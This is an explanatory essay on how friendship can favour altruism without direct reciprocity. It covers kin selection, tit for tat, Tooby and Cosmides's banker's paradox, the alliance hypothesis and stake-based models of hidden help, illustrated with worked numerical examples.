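# How friendship and long-term relationships can favour altruistic motives without direct reciprocity

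## What is puzzling about help between friends?

People regularly make large sacrifices to help close friends. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers study this as part of a larger problem, the evolution of altruism. Natural selection favours traits that help their bearers to survive and reproduce, so it is not obvious why it would have made people willing to sacrifice so much for someone outside the family.

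Suppose Ruth gets cancer and her friend Maria, who is not a relative, looks after her for eight months. Maria drives her to the hospital, cooks, sits up with her at night, and uses up her own leave and some of her savings. Both women know that Ruth may die, or may never be well enough to do the same for Maria. Maria would be hurt if anyone called her care an investment.

In everyday speech, Maria is an altruist because of what she intends. Biologists define altruism by its effects, regardless of intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when its behaviour raises the reproductive fitness of others, meaning their expected number of offspring, and lowers its own. By this definition, a sterile worker ant, which presumably has no intentions, is as altruistic as an animal can be, because it leaves no offspring and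 spends its life helping to raise the queen's.

Whether help counts as altruism also depends on the time span. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, count costs and benefits over a whole lifetime. They call help that costs something today but brings back more in ten years "mutual benefit", and reserve "altruism" for help that leaves the helper worse off over that lifetime. Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, drop the cost from the definition and ask whether an organism has adaptations for delivering benefits to others. Maria's conduct needs explaining under either definition, because someone who enjoyed Ruth's company but drifted away when Ruth fell ill would have saved eight months of effort.

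### The two classic explanations

The older explanation is kin selection, which William Hamilton worked out in 1964. A gene that makes its bearers help their relatives can spread, because relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

rb > c

Here c is the expected number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the expected number the recipient gains. Their relatedness, r, is the probability that a given gene copy in one is also present in the other because both inherited it from a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

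Suppose an act of help reduces the helper's expected number of children by one and increases the recipient's by three. If the recipient is a sister, rb is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours helping. If she is a cousin, rb is only 0.375, and selection opposes it. For an unrelated friend, r is zero, so no benefit is large enough to satisfy the rule.

For altruism to evolve, altruists' help must go to other altruists more often than it would by chance, and kinship is only one way of meeting this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with organisms that meet once, in pairs. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each and two selfish organisms get 5 each, while in a mixed pair the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. If a fraction p of the population are altruists and pairs form at random, an altruist can expect 11p and a selfish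 organism 5 + 15p, so selfish organisms do better at every value of p. If each type meets only its own, altruists do better, with 11 units to 5. Altruists might create some of this sorting by seeking one another out as partners, which could help explain friendship, but this assumes that they can recognise one another, and in nature kinship remains the main source of such sorting.

Robert Trivers proposed the other classic explanation in 1971, which he called reciprocal altruism. Helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the recipient is likely to return the favour. West and colleagues point out that "altruism" is a misnomer here, since the helper gains more than it loses over a lifetime, and that "direct reciprocity" is the better name.

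The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its plainest version is the donation game, the subject of *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*. In each round two players decide, at the same moment, whether to help. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player b. With the same numbers as before, b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs in one round are:

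| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player helps | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Player refuses | b = 3 | 0 |

Refusing leaves a player one unit better off whatever the partner does. If the players meet only once, both therefore do best to refuse, and they each end up with 0 instead of the 2 they would get if both helped.

Repetition changes this. Let w be the probability, after each round, that the two will meet for another. And let one player follow tit for tat, a strategy with two rules: help in the first round, and after that do whatever the partner did last time. Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so each of them can expect (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who always refuses gets b from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. Helping does better when

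(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to wb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round must be above one third. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with that chance in place of relatedness.

The calculation also works for other payoffs. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives a general form, in which a player who helps a reciprocating partner expects R/(1 − w) and one who always refuses expects T + wP/(1 − w). R is the payoff when both help, P the payoff when both refuse, and T the payoff for refusing a partner who helps. With the encyclopedia's values of R = 11, P = 5 and T = 20, tit for tat beats constant refusal only if w exceeds 0.6.

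Robert Axelrod and Hamilton made tit for tat famous with *The evolution of cooperation* (1981). It earned the most in their computer tournament between a large number of strategies. They also showed that reciprocity, once common, can resist invasion by other strategies. It is harder for reciprocity to get started, because a lone tit-for-tat player among constant refusers loses c to each new partner and never gets it back. Tit-for-tat players therefore need to meet each other often enough to make up the loss.

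Clear cases in other animals are fairly rare, but one experiment with flycatchers comes close to the model. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe how Krams and colleagues gave pairs of these birds a choice between two neighbouring pairs, each with an owl nearby. Only one of the neighbouring pairs had helped them against an owl before. Of 32 pairs, 30 went to attack the owl near their former helpers, 2 stayed at the nest, and none aided the neighbours who had failed to help.

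### Where reciprocity runs into trouble

Nothing in Maria's case suggests that she is keeping score, but that does not by itself count against Trivers's theory, which already covered friendship. He treated liking, sympathy, gratitude, trust, guilt and moral indignation as emotions that regulate an exchange of favours. On his account, people like those who are likely to reciprocate, and they feel more sympathy the worse another's plight is, so help goes where it does most good. Gratitude moves the recipient to return the favour, and indignation deters cheats. A person with these emotions could reciprocate very well without ever thinking about repayment.

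Friends' dislike of keeping accounts is weaker evidence against reciprocity than it may seem. Many people would be put off by a friend who answered a dinner invitation with an exact payment for the food. This counts against the idea that friends consciously trade and, to a lesser degree, against any version of reciprocity that depends on accurate records. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, note that direct reciprocity requires individuals to keep track of past interactions, which people remember poorly over long periods. They therefore study strategies that need very little memory. Tit for tat, for example, needs only the partner's last move. Friends might likewise need only a vague sense that the other has been good to them.

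Help for people who cannot repay is harder to explain by reciprocity. The players in the donation game are alike, so b is both what the recipient gains and what the helper will gain when the roles are reversed. When one friend is ill, the two amounts can differ. Maria's care may be worth an enormous amount to Ruth, but Maria's return depends on what Ruth can later do for her, which is now less. The chance of a later interaction, w, has also fallen. Even if the returns stay at 3, a fall in w to 0.2 makes wb 0.6, which is below the cost of 1. A partner who helps only for the returns should therefore leave at about the point where Maria starts cancelling her holidays.

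Secret help is even harder to explain by direct reciprocity. If Maria quietly pays Ruth's overdue rent and lets her believe that the landlord made a mistake, Ruth cannot return the favour because she does not know about it. If Ruth were playing tit for tat, she would count the month as one in which Maria refused to help, and would refuse to help Maria in turn, even though Maria had paid her rent.

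Someone who favours reciprocity can reply that these are misfires, because emotions that evolved to manage exchange may persist even when exchange becomes impossible. West and colleagues make a similar point about laboratory games in which people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. They argue that a psychological mechanism that is beneficial overall can produce imperfect behaviour in particular situations. This may explain the laboratory results, but it is less convincing for help given to sick and dying friends, because anonymous one-off games are odd and recent, while people have presumably had sick and dying friends for as long as they have had friends. If helping them was a large burden and really brought no return, selection had plenty of time to make sympathy more discriminating. There might be returns, however, and friendship might turn out to be reciprocity over a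 very long time. Settling that requires evidence from long-term partners.

### What selection favours and what people want

Much of the argument about friendship confuses why a disposition evolved with what the person who has it wants. West and colleagues illustrate the difference with Niko Tinbergen's work on black-headed gulls, which remove broken eggshells from their nests. A gull is more likely to carry off an object that is white or egg-coloured, has frilly edges and weighs almost nothing. Biologists call this description of the mechanism the proximate explanation. The ultimate explanation, which concerns survival value, is that herring gulls are less likely to find a brood with no shells nearby. Both explanations are true and they do not compete, and the gull need not know the second.

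"Because she loves her" is a proximate explanation of Maria's conduct. It may be entirely correct and still leave the evolutionary question open. De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023), in *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization*, raise the same problem about research on giving to strangers. In dictator games, where one person divides money with an anonymous other who has no say, people give away 28% on average, and 63% give something. Researchers typically explain this by assuming that people care about what others get. De Dreu and colleagues accept this as a proximate explanation, but they object that others can exploit anyone who helps unconditionally, so researchers still have to explain how such caring evolved.

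The opposite mistake is to conclude that because caring for friends benefited Maria's ancestors, she must ultimately be seeking that benefit herself. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, gives the example of parents. If taking good care of one's children is an evolutionary advantage, parents who really care about their children may well leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to. Selection will then have produced sincere concern, even though the parents never think about the evolutionary advantage. An act can also be psychologically altruistic without being biologically altruistic, since a kind act may have no effect on anyone's fitness.

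None of this proves that selection produced sincere concern for friends. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, points out that evolutionary models explain behaviour, and that any psychological trait that causes the behaviour would fit them. If helping a sick friend is advantageous in a model, the help could come from love, habit, fear of disgrace or shrewd calculation. An altruistic motive is a disposition to want another's welfare for its own sake, whatever evolutionary advantage produced the disposition. Inferring such a motive from the model requires a further argument about why caring would work better than the alternatives.

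Direct reciprocity means helping a partner because the partner will notice and return the help, or will withhold help otherwise. If we set direct reciprocity aside, the advantage of helping cannot depend on the recipient noticing and responding. This excludes tit for tat, and also favours that people do only for fear of losing a friend's goodwill. Helpers can still benefit in other ways, and selection would have worked against helping friends if it had brought no advantage to helpers or their kin.

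Reciprocity can be hard to distinguish from other benefits of helping, as one of Trivers's own examples shows. On coral reefs, small cleaner fish eat parasites from the mouths of large fish. When a predator attacks a large fish with a cleaner in its mouth, the large fish waits for the cleaner to get out before it flees, although it could swallow the cleaner. Trivers saw this as reciprocity because the large fish returns to the same cleaner again and again. But the cleaner does not have to notice that it was spared or feel obliged. It eats parasites because they are food, so the large fish only needs it to stay alive. On the strict definition, this benefit does not depend on reciprocity.

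West and colleagues also mention species in which everyone in a larger group survives better or finds more food, so an animal can gain by helping to raise young that are not its own, even if none of them ever helps it in return. De Dreu and colleagues treat genetic relatedness as just one source of what they call fitness interdependence, the degree to which two individuals affect each other's future payoffs. Helpers can also benefit through reputation. Neighbours who see Maria at Ruth's bedside may want her for a friend, although that would not explain why she paid the rent in secret.

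## What is the banker's paradox, and how could being irreplaceable solve it?

When the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides published their account of friendship in 1996, the two established explanations of altruism were kin selection and reciprocity. Tooby and Cosmides thought altruism could also evolve in other ways. Their explanation of friendship starts with the person in trouble, who needs help most when she has least to offer in return.

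### Asking what helping is for

Tooby and Cosmides don't define altruism by what the altruist loses, because they think that picks out the wrong cases. A gazelle that walks up to a hidden lion and is eaten loses its life and feeds the lion, so it fits the classical definition, but nothing in a gazelle is built for feeding lions. Machinery that reliably delivers benefits to others needs explaining because its parts, like the eye's lens, iris and focusing muscles, are very unlikely to come together by chance. Genes for such machinery must still gain more than they lose, so helping that takes little from the helper, or benefits it, should be more common than helping that takes a lot.

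This helps explain how reciprocity could get started, which is hard for a lone tit-for-tat player to achieve. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a population in which no animal takes account of the others. The animals will still help one another by accident. For example, one that knows the way back to camp helps a lost companion who follows it. An animal will also often have several options that are about equally good for itself but have very different effects on its neighbour, and a small reward can then change which one it chooses.

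Suppose X can forage along either of two routes, each worth 5 units to X, and one also drives game worth 3 units towards Y. If Y gives X half a unit each time X takes that route, X does better by taking it, and Y is 2.5 units better off. This works as long as X is self-interested and can learn which actions benefit it, even if X never rewards others. Once such rewards are common, animals can begin to act solely for the reward, and the population can move on to full exchange.

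But X has to connect the reward with what its action did for Y, and animals do not learn every connection equally well. Rats, for example, readily learn that a food made them sick, but not that it brought on an electric shock. If X cannot sort its actions by their effects on others, it will not repeat the right one, and Y will have wasted the reward. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that the lack of this ability, more than the sacrifice involved in helping, keeps exchange rare in nature.

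All of this concerns exchange, so it does not explain why Maria nurses Ruth. For cases like hers they needed a separate argument.

### Why the needy are bad investments

The banker's paradox is named after a common complaint that banks lend only to people who do not need the money. A banker has a limited amount to lend and goes out of business if too many loans fail. People in desperate need of money are the most likely to default, so they are the last to get a loan.

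Tooby and Cosmides argue that our ancestors faced the same choice as a banker, but with food, time and risk instead of money. An afternoon spent feeding one person could not be spent on anyone else. Someone deciding whom to help should therefore have considered not only the other person's honesty, but also whether she would be able to return the help and whether helping somebody else would bring the helper more in return. Serious illness or injury makes her a worse choice on both counts. She may die, remain disabled, leave the group or lose her standing in it, and so never return the help, while healthy people nearby can return favours next week. Selection would seem to favour abandoning her, even if she has never cheated anyone.

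Slightly better terms of trade in good times are worth little compared with surviving a broken leg, so any trait that made others stay through a crisis would have been a large advantage. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Friendship and Deep Engagement Relationships*, a summary from Tooby and Cosmides's research group, describes close friendship as a form of insurance against such crises. It points to fieldwork in which foragers often suffered illnesses and injuries that left them dependent on others for food.

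Not every emergency creates the paradox. If a woman is drowning within reach of the shore, a passer-by can hold out a branch. This takes almost no effort, and a minute later she is as able to return favours as she ever was. Helping her may even be a better investment than helping someone who is safe, because the same small effort is worth so much more to her. Ordinary reciprocity can explain this kind of help, but it less easily explains nursing someone through a life-threatening disease, because that takes months and the patient may die anyway.

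### Y, Z and the value of being hard to replace

Tooby and Cosmides's solution depends on what the helper would lose. They imagine a person, X, with two associates, Y and Z. Z gives X more than Y does, but other people nearby could supply what Z supplies, while nobody else supplies what Y does. If Y and Z both fall ill, X may do best to save Y and abandon Z, even though Z has been more generous.

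They give no figures, but some simple ones show how this works. Let V be everything X can expect to receive from a partner in future if she recovers, and A the part of it that X could get from others if she died. The loss X avoids by saving her is then V − A. Let p be the amount by which X's help raises her chance of recovery, and c the cost of helping, including whatever else X could have done with the time. Helping pays when

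p(V − A) > c.

Suppose that nursing costs 3 units and raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 80%, so that p is 0.6.

| | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Future benefits to X (V) | 10 | 6 |
| Available from others (A) | 9 | 0 |
| X's loss if she dies (V − A) | 1 | 6 |
| Expected gain from nursing, 0.6(V − A) | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Gain minus the cost of 3 | −2.4 | +0.6 |

X should nurse Y and leave Z. If nobody else could supply what Z gives, X should nurse her too, because X would give up 3 units to gain 6. If Z were drowning and X could certainly save her by holding out a branch, X should do so even though Z is replaceable, because X would give up only 0.1 units to gain 1.

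X's stake in the partner, V − A, does not depend on whether the partner knows who helped her. If Y is the only person in the band who speaks the neighbours' dialect, X benefits from her recovery even if she never learns who brought her food. Similarly, if eviction would have sent Ruth to another city, Maria benefits from secretly paying her rent because it keeps her friend nearby, even without Ruth's gratitude. Researchers have since used formal models to work out when such a stake is large enough for unseen help to benefit the helper overall.

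If nothing Maria does can affect whether Ruth recovers, p is zero, and Maria's stake gives her no reason to help, however irreplaceable Ruth is. Irreplaceability can therefore explain why people nurse friends who might recover, but it doesn't directly explain why they sit with friends who are certain to die. Perhaps ancestral helpers seldom knew which cases were hopeless, or a disposition to stay brings other advantages, but either explanation goes beyond the original argument.

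A friend's stake in you also does not cover everything that is good for you. Tooby and Cosmides describe a true friend as invested in your survival and your physical and social welfare, but not necessarily in your having children. On their account, the friend's help serves to keep you alive and to preserve whatever else makes you willing and able to keep providing benefits. So a friend's stake can conflict with your interests. For example, if you would be happier in a distant town, a friend who finds you irreplaceable stands to lose if you move there.

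### A limited number of places

Friendships take time and nobody can be in two places at once, so Tooby and Cosmides suggest that each person has a limited number of friendship niches, or places for close associates. On their account, a person does best by filling these niches with the people who will bring the greatest long-run return, of which a record of returned favours is only a small part.

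Much of a friend's value comes from side benefits, which economists call positive externalities. A good pathfinder is worth walking with even if she never does you a favour. Someone who understands you quickly is easier to work with. A person who wants the same things as you will improve your surroundings while pleasing herself, as when a housemate keeps the heating at the temperature you both prefer. It also helps if you share enemies. Many of these advantages are visible early, which could explain why people sometimes take a strong liking to someone at a first meeting, before either has done the other a favour.

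The most important quality in a friend for solving the banker's paradox is that she finds *you* hard to replace, because this gives her a reason to stay when you are ill. She may be hard to identify. In good times, true friends and fair-weather friends behave much alike, and anyone benefits from being taken for a true friend by a person who is doing well. A crisis shows which is which, but by then it is too late to start looking. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that this is why people remember for so long who helped them in a bad time, and why a safe modern life can be lonely. Without a crisis, someone may have plenty of warm acquaintances and never find out which of them would stay.

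There is some evidence for the idea of limited places. In *Multichannel social signatures and persistent features of ego networks*, Heydari, Roberts and colleagues (2018) analysed the calls and text messages of 506,330 customers of a European mobile operator over seven months, and of 24 British students over the 18 months in which they left school for university or work. They ranked each person's contacts by their share of the communication and compared the first half of the period with the second. A few contacts received a disproportionate share, and the way a person divided communication across these ranks was fairly stable even as the contacts changed. One would expect this if newcomers tend to take places that others have left. But phone records cannot show whether the top contacts were friends, parents or lovers, or whether any of them would help in a crisis.

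Research on what people want from friends also fits the view that repayment is secondary. *How do you build the perfect friend?* used forced-choice experiments to find out which traits people put first. Dolan (2024) reports in *What makes someone a perfect friend?* that loyalty, reliability, trustworthiness and honesty were necessities, while conscientiousness about debts was a luxury. If people treated friends strictly as trading partners, we would expect them to give debts a higher priority.

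However, competition for places brings back something close to reciprocity. Tooby and Cosmides compare it to a bidding war, in which people keep providing benefits because a friend might switch to someone more rewarding. If Maria is kind to Ruth because Ruth would otherwise drift away, her kindness works only if Ruth notices it, which makes it direct reciprocity on the strict definition. Their account therefore contains two reasons to help a friend. One is to keep her alive and nearby, and the other is to stay attractive to her. Only the first can explain secret help. Easy switching can weaken the first reason while strengthening the second, because it makes everyone more replaceable. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* presents a formal model in which partner choice has both effects named in the title.

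### How a small stake could grow

The most ambitious part of the argument is a feedback loop. If Maria has a stake in Ruth, Maria is one of the few people who would help Ruth in a crisis. That makes Maria valuable to Ruth, so Ruth gains a stake in Maria. Ruth is then likely to help Maria in a crisis too, which increases Maria's stake in Ruth, and so on. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to runaway sexual selection, in which a slight preference for some trait in mates can grow very strong.

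In their clearest example, an unmarried, childless aunt may have no way of passing on her genes except through her nephew, so she would sacrifice a great deal for him. He would lose a great deal if she died, so he can benefit from taking a risk to save her. He would be protecting someone with a stake in his welfare, rather than returning a favour or earning her help, which she would give him anyway.

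They say that the process can run away "under the right conditions", but they do not say what would stop it. A small piece of algebra helps here. Suppose Maria begins with a stake of 1 in Ruth, because Ruth is the only other person in town who speaks her language, and Ruth begins with no stake in Maria. Let k be the extra stake that each of them acquires for every unit of stake the other has in her. Then

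Maria's stake = 1 + k × Ruth's stake

Ruth's stake = k × Maria's stake

Solving the two equations gives Maria a stake of 1/(1 − k²) and Ruth a stake of k/(1 − k²). If k is 0.5, the stakes settle at about 1.3 for Maria and 0.7 for Ruth, so the loop adds little. If k is 0.9, they settle at about 5.3 and 4.7, so a small, one-sided start leads to a large and nearly equal attachment. If k is 1, the stakes grow without limit.

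So a great deal depends on k, which varies with how people live. It will be high where crises are frequent, where one person's help makes a big difference, and where nobody else would step in. On the last point, Tooby and Cosmides add that a supporter matters to you only insofar as her support is not redundant. They also think that a slight initial preference has the most effect among people with few other social options. By contrast, k should be low where people can rely on hospitals, savings and relatives. It must also fall as the attachment grows, because Maria cannot spend more than all her time or risk more than her life for Ruth. This limits how far the process can go. The verbal argument doesn't establish whether real friendships come anywhere near that limit, which is an empirical question.

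The loop also depends on each woman recognising that the other values her. If Ruth never notices that Maria does, her own attachment does not grow, and if people can easily fake affection, she would be unwise to respond to it. The loop still differs from repayment, because Ruth only has to know that Maria cares about her, not what Maria has done for her on any particular occasion.

### What people should be like if this is right

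If being irreplaceable saved lives, selection should have given people a strong interest in it. Tooby and Cosmides predict seven traits. People should:

- want others to recognise and value them as individuals;
- notice which of their qualities others value and cannot easily find elsewhere;
- work on the skills and habits that make them harder to replace;
- try to convince others that they have such qualities;
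- prefer groups that lack what they can offer;
- avoid groups where it is unwanted or already plentiful;
- become jealous when a rival with similar qualities turns up, and try to keep the rival away from their friends.

In 1996 Tooby and Cosmides knew of no experiments on any of these traits, but they could cite a decade of experiments on exchange, which showed that people are good at detecting cheats who take a benefit without giving anything in return. Their evidence for the new account was everyday observation. People praise one another as irreplaceable and complain of feeling anonymous in large societies, and siblings grow up surprisingly different. These observations fit other accounts too. A wish to stand out could equally have evolved because it attracts mates or raises status. The fourth trait also allows for a good deal of bluffing.

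Researchers have since tested the more specific prediction, about jealousy. In a 2009 dissertation, Brandy Burkett asked American students what made their best friend uniquely valuable. Many said that the friend would be there when they had a problem, but the most common answer was that they were on the same wavelength, which Burkett calls mental coordination. If that is what makes a friend hard to replace, a newcomer on the same wavelength as your friend should be more threatening than one who merely takes up her time.

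Fernandez, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Induction of Friendship Jealousy*, repeated Burkett's test with 305 people in Chile. Each participant read one of three stories about their best friend and a newcomer, then rated their own jealousy from 1 to 5. Jealousy averaged 2.17 when the friend spent more time with the newcomer but still had a closer understanding with the participant, 2.67 when the newcomer had the closer understanding but not the time, and 3.14 when the newcomer had both.

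Tooby and Cosmides's account predicts this order, although half a point on a five-point scale is not a large difference. The participants were mostly young, and they were imagining their jealousy. Cosmides and Burkett were among the researchers, so the result should ideally be repeated by people with no stake in the theory. The stories also changed more than one thing, since in Burkett's version the friend who is on the newcomer's wavelength also takes her troubles to the newcomer first. Participants may have minded losing first place more than losing a unique quality, and a rival theory holds that first place is what matters.

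### Friends as allies

DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship*, propose that friendship evolved at least partly to gather supporters for future quarrels. The number of people on each side usually decides human conflicts, from family arguments to killings, so it helps to have supporters before a quarrel begins.

A simple game shows how alliances differ from trade. Three players each choose one of the others. If two choose each other, they get half a point each and the third loses a point. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. One player can gain only if another loses, so a player cannot be everyone's ally. Tit for tat gives no guidance when two people who have both been good to you fall out, because you cannot return both kindnesses.

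An ally's value therefore depends on where she ranks you among her other friends. If she ranks your opponent higher, you cannot count on her. According to *I'll Be Your Best Friend If You'll Be Mine*, a Penn Today article on the research, an ally becomes less valuable with each further alliance she makes. On this view, people should rank their friends by how highly those friends rank them. They should also keep the ranking private, because a friend who learns that she ranks low may shift her loyalty to someone else.

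DeScioli and Kurzban tested this in three studies, with 54 students, 49 people in a Philadelphia park and 182 people online. Participants ranked their ten closest friends, excluding relatives and romantic partners, and estimated their own rank among each friend's friends. They also rated the benefits they received from each friendship, how similar they were to the friend and how many secrets they shared, among other things. In all three studies, perceived rank best predicted how highly participants ranked a friend. With the other measures held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived rank multiplied the odds of a friend being ranked higher by 5.4 among the students, 2.2 in the park and 3.4 online. The same increase in benefits received multiplied the odds by between 1.6 and 1.8. How caring the friend was made no significant difference.

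Participants who divided 100 points among their ten friends gave nearly a quarter to their best friend. They divided the points more evenly when they imagined that the friends would see the result, which is what we would expect if people prefer to hide how they rank their friends.

Participants were guessing their own rank, however, and someone who adores a friend may assume that the feeling is mutual. *Best Friends* (DeScioli, Kurzban and colleagues, 2011) avoided this problem by using data from MySpace, a social network whose users publicly listed their top friends in order. With about 11 million profiles, the researchers could often see how two friends ranked each other. Among roughly 880,000 people whose first and second friends ranked them differently, 69% had put first the friend who ranked them higher. Living closer predicted the choice in 56% of the cases where one friend lived closer,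 and the friend's popularity predicted almost nothing. When the researchers compared first and eighth friends, the share who had put first the friend who ranked them higher rose to 89%.

These data record real decisions by a great many people, but they do not show which ranking came first. MySpace users often asked friends for a higher place. If Ruth moves Maria up because Maria has just moved her up, they are trading favours, and the theory was meant to replace trade as an explanation. Neither dataset includes anyone taking sides in a quarrel.

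The alliance hypothesis overlaps with Tooby and Cosmides's theory. DeScioli and Kurzban regard the growth of loyalty between allies as a special case of the self-reinforcing process that Tooby and Cosmides described. Both theories predict that people will value those who value them, and both predict jealousy. They differ on which kind of emergency friends are for, and the alliance hypothesis has some difficulty explaining why Maria would nurse Ruth, who is too ill to leave her bed and so would be little help in a quarrel. Maria would have to be hoping for future support, which makes sense only if Ruth is irreplaceable because another ally who ranks Maria first would be hard to find.

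Jealousy is a better way to distinguish the two accounts. Suppose Ruth makes a new friend who offers her nothing that Maria does, but whom she comes to like more than Maria. On Tooby and Cosmides's account, Maria has little reason to be jealous, since she is as hard to replace as before. The alliance account predicts that she should be very jealous, because she has dropped in Ruth's ranking of friends. The Chilean experiment could not separate these predictions because, in its stories, the newcomer who took over Maria's role also took her rank.

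## When does it pay to help a partner who will never know?

When Maria secretly pays Ruth's rent, she earns no gratitude and doesn't rank higher among Ruth's friends. Maria may still gain because her help keeps Ruth in town. Tooby and Cosmides made this argument without a formal model, and biologists had been developing a similar idea since the 1980s, mostly about animals. Formal models now show how much Maria must gain for secret help to leave her better off, and how that gain changes when she could easily find another friend.

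### One idea with several names

The biologist Richard Connor introduced the term "pseudo-reciprocity" in 1986. In *The Benefits of Mutualism*, Connor (1995) distinguishes three ways one organism can come to benefit another. It may benefit the other as a by-product of looking after itself. It may invest, giving something up to benefit the other because this tends to bring a larger return. Or the other may take the benefit, as a tapeworm does. Pseudo-reciprocity is investment in another's by-products. A helps B, which makes B more likely to act in ways that benefit B directly and A incidentally.

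Impala, for example, help tick-eating birds called oxpeckers reach awkward places such as the inside of the ear. The birds get a meal and the impala lose their ticks. Plants can make this kind of investment too. When caterpillars damage the leaves of the tree *Catalpa speciosa*, those leaves secrete more nectar than undamaged ones. The nectar attracts predatory insects, which attack the caterpillars only to feed themselves. Trivers's large fish may be doing something similar when it spares its cleaner.

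Connor contrasts pseudo-reciprocity with reciprocity mainly on cheating. In a reciprocal exchange, either side can take the help and give back less than the other expects. Neither side can cheat in this way in pseudo-reciprocity, because B's "return" is something B does for its own benefit. B can still mislead A about how much help it needs. If Ruth exaggerates her arrears, Maria will pay more than is needed to keep Ruth in town.

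Ilan Eshel and Avner Shaked called their version of the idea "partnership" in 2001. In models of this kind, selection favours moderate help because helping keeps alive a partner whom the helper may need later. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) lists eight names for the principle, including "group augmentation", "vested interests" and Tooby and Cosmides's "irreplaceability". The names differ slightly in meaning. Pseudo-reciprocity is a behaviour, a stake is the benefit that makes the behaviour worthwhile, and irreplaceability affects the size of the stake.

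Gilbert Roberts, who wrote about "interdependence" in 2005, used a simple rule. Suppose that helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b, as before. Let s be the helper's stake in the recipient, measured as the amount the helper gains for each unit the recipient gains. Helping then pays when

sb > c.

*Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* illustrates this with two people who must work together for their livelihood, so each does well only if the other does. If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the partner 3, the helper gains overall whenever s is above one third.

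This rule has the same form as Hamilton's rule and the condition for tit for tat. But the tit-for-tat condition applies only if the recipient responds to being helped, whereas the helper gets sb even if the recipient never knows about the help. Unlike relatedness, which is fixed for life, a stake can also change quickly. If Maria and Ruth run a bakery together, each has a large stake in the other's health, and most of that stake disappears when they sell the business.

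In Roberts's rule, the stake s is a given value. To use the rule, we need to know where a stake comes from and how large it is likely to be.

### What a rescue is worth

In *Reciprocity creates a stake in one's partner* (2020), the psychologist Pat Barclay used a model to show that ordinary reciprocity can give people a stake in their partners. Barclay restates the model in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*.

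Two partners are playing the donation game and helping each other in every round, and each would stop if the other stopped. Each therefore gains b − c per round. As in the calculation for tit for tat, w is the chance of another round and the relationship lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, counting the present one. A cooperative partner is therefore worth (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. Now suppose that the partner is about to die, emigrate, go bankrupt or become unable to cooperate for some other reason, and that a single payment of a would prevent it. Someone without a partner pays nothing and receives nothing, so a helper who does not pay gets 0 from then on. A helper who pays gets (b − c)/(1 − w) − a. The rescue is worth it when

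(b − c)/(1 − w) > a.

This calculation is the same whether or not the partner learns of the rescue. The partner keeps cooperating afterwards because the helper does, just as before.

With b = 3 and c = 1, each round brings a net gain of 2. If the chance of another round is 0.5, the partner is worth 4 units. At 0.8 the partner is worth 10, and at 0.95, 40. So a sacrifice can be worthwhile for an old friend but not for someone you met on holiday, even if you do both the same small favours. The sacrifice can also be much larger than any single favour the friend does in return. A friend who gives 3 units at a time could make up for a loss of 30 only over many rounds, but the helper doesn't need extra favours in return, as long as the usual ones continue.

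The same formula covers partners who never deliberately help. If their benefits are by-products, the helper doesn't have to give anything to keep them coming, so c is zero and the partner is worth b/(1 − w). Barclay's example is a tree, which grows leaves for its own benefit but also shades the organisms living under it. Those organisms would benefit from protecting the tree, even though it cannot know that they did.

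### When the partner could be replaced

Barclay's 2025 model adds a third party who might take the partner's place. If the partner is lost, the helper has probability f of forming a relationship with the third party. For simplicity, the newcomer is as cooperative as the old partner, and a relationship with either is worth V = (b − c)/(1 − w).

Help no longer has to be certain to work, either. Without help, the partner survives the round with probability w. With help, which again costs a, the probability rises to w + Δw. If the help is secret, the expected payoffs are:

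Not helping: wV + (1 − w)fV

Helping: (w + Δw)V + (1 − w − Δw)fV − a

Each line adds up the two ways of having a partner in future. Either the present partner survives, or she does not and the third party replaces her. Subtracting the payoff for not helping from the payoff for helping leaves ΔwV − ΔwfV − a, so hidden help pays when

(1 − f)Δw(b − c)/(1 − w) > a.

This is the inequality used earlier for Tooby and Cosmides's Y and Z, where helping was worthwhile if p(V − A) was greater than the cost. Here Δw replaces p, the improvement in the partner's chances, and fV replaces A, the part of her value available elsewhere. The quantity 1 − f represents Tooby and Cosmides's idea of irreplaceability.

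For example, if a = 1, c = 1, w = 0.3, b = 3 and Δw = 0.6, then V is 2/0.7, or about 2.86.

| Chance of a replacement (f) | Payoff without helping | Payoff with hidden help | Gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.57 | +0.71 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 1.63 | +0.37 |
| 0.42 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.46 | 1.80 | −0.66 |

Hidden help has a lower payoff than abandoning the partner once f passes about 0.42. Both payoffs rise as replacements become easier to find, because people who lose a partner spend less time alone. But the payoff for abandoning the partner rises much faster, since someone who abandons her is more likely to need a replacement.

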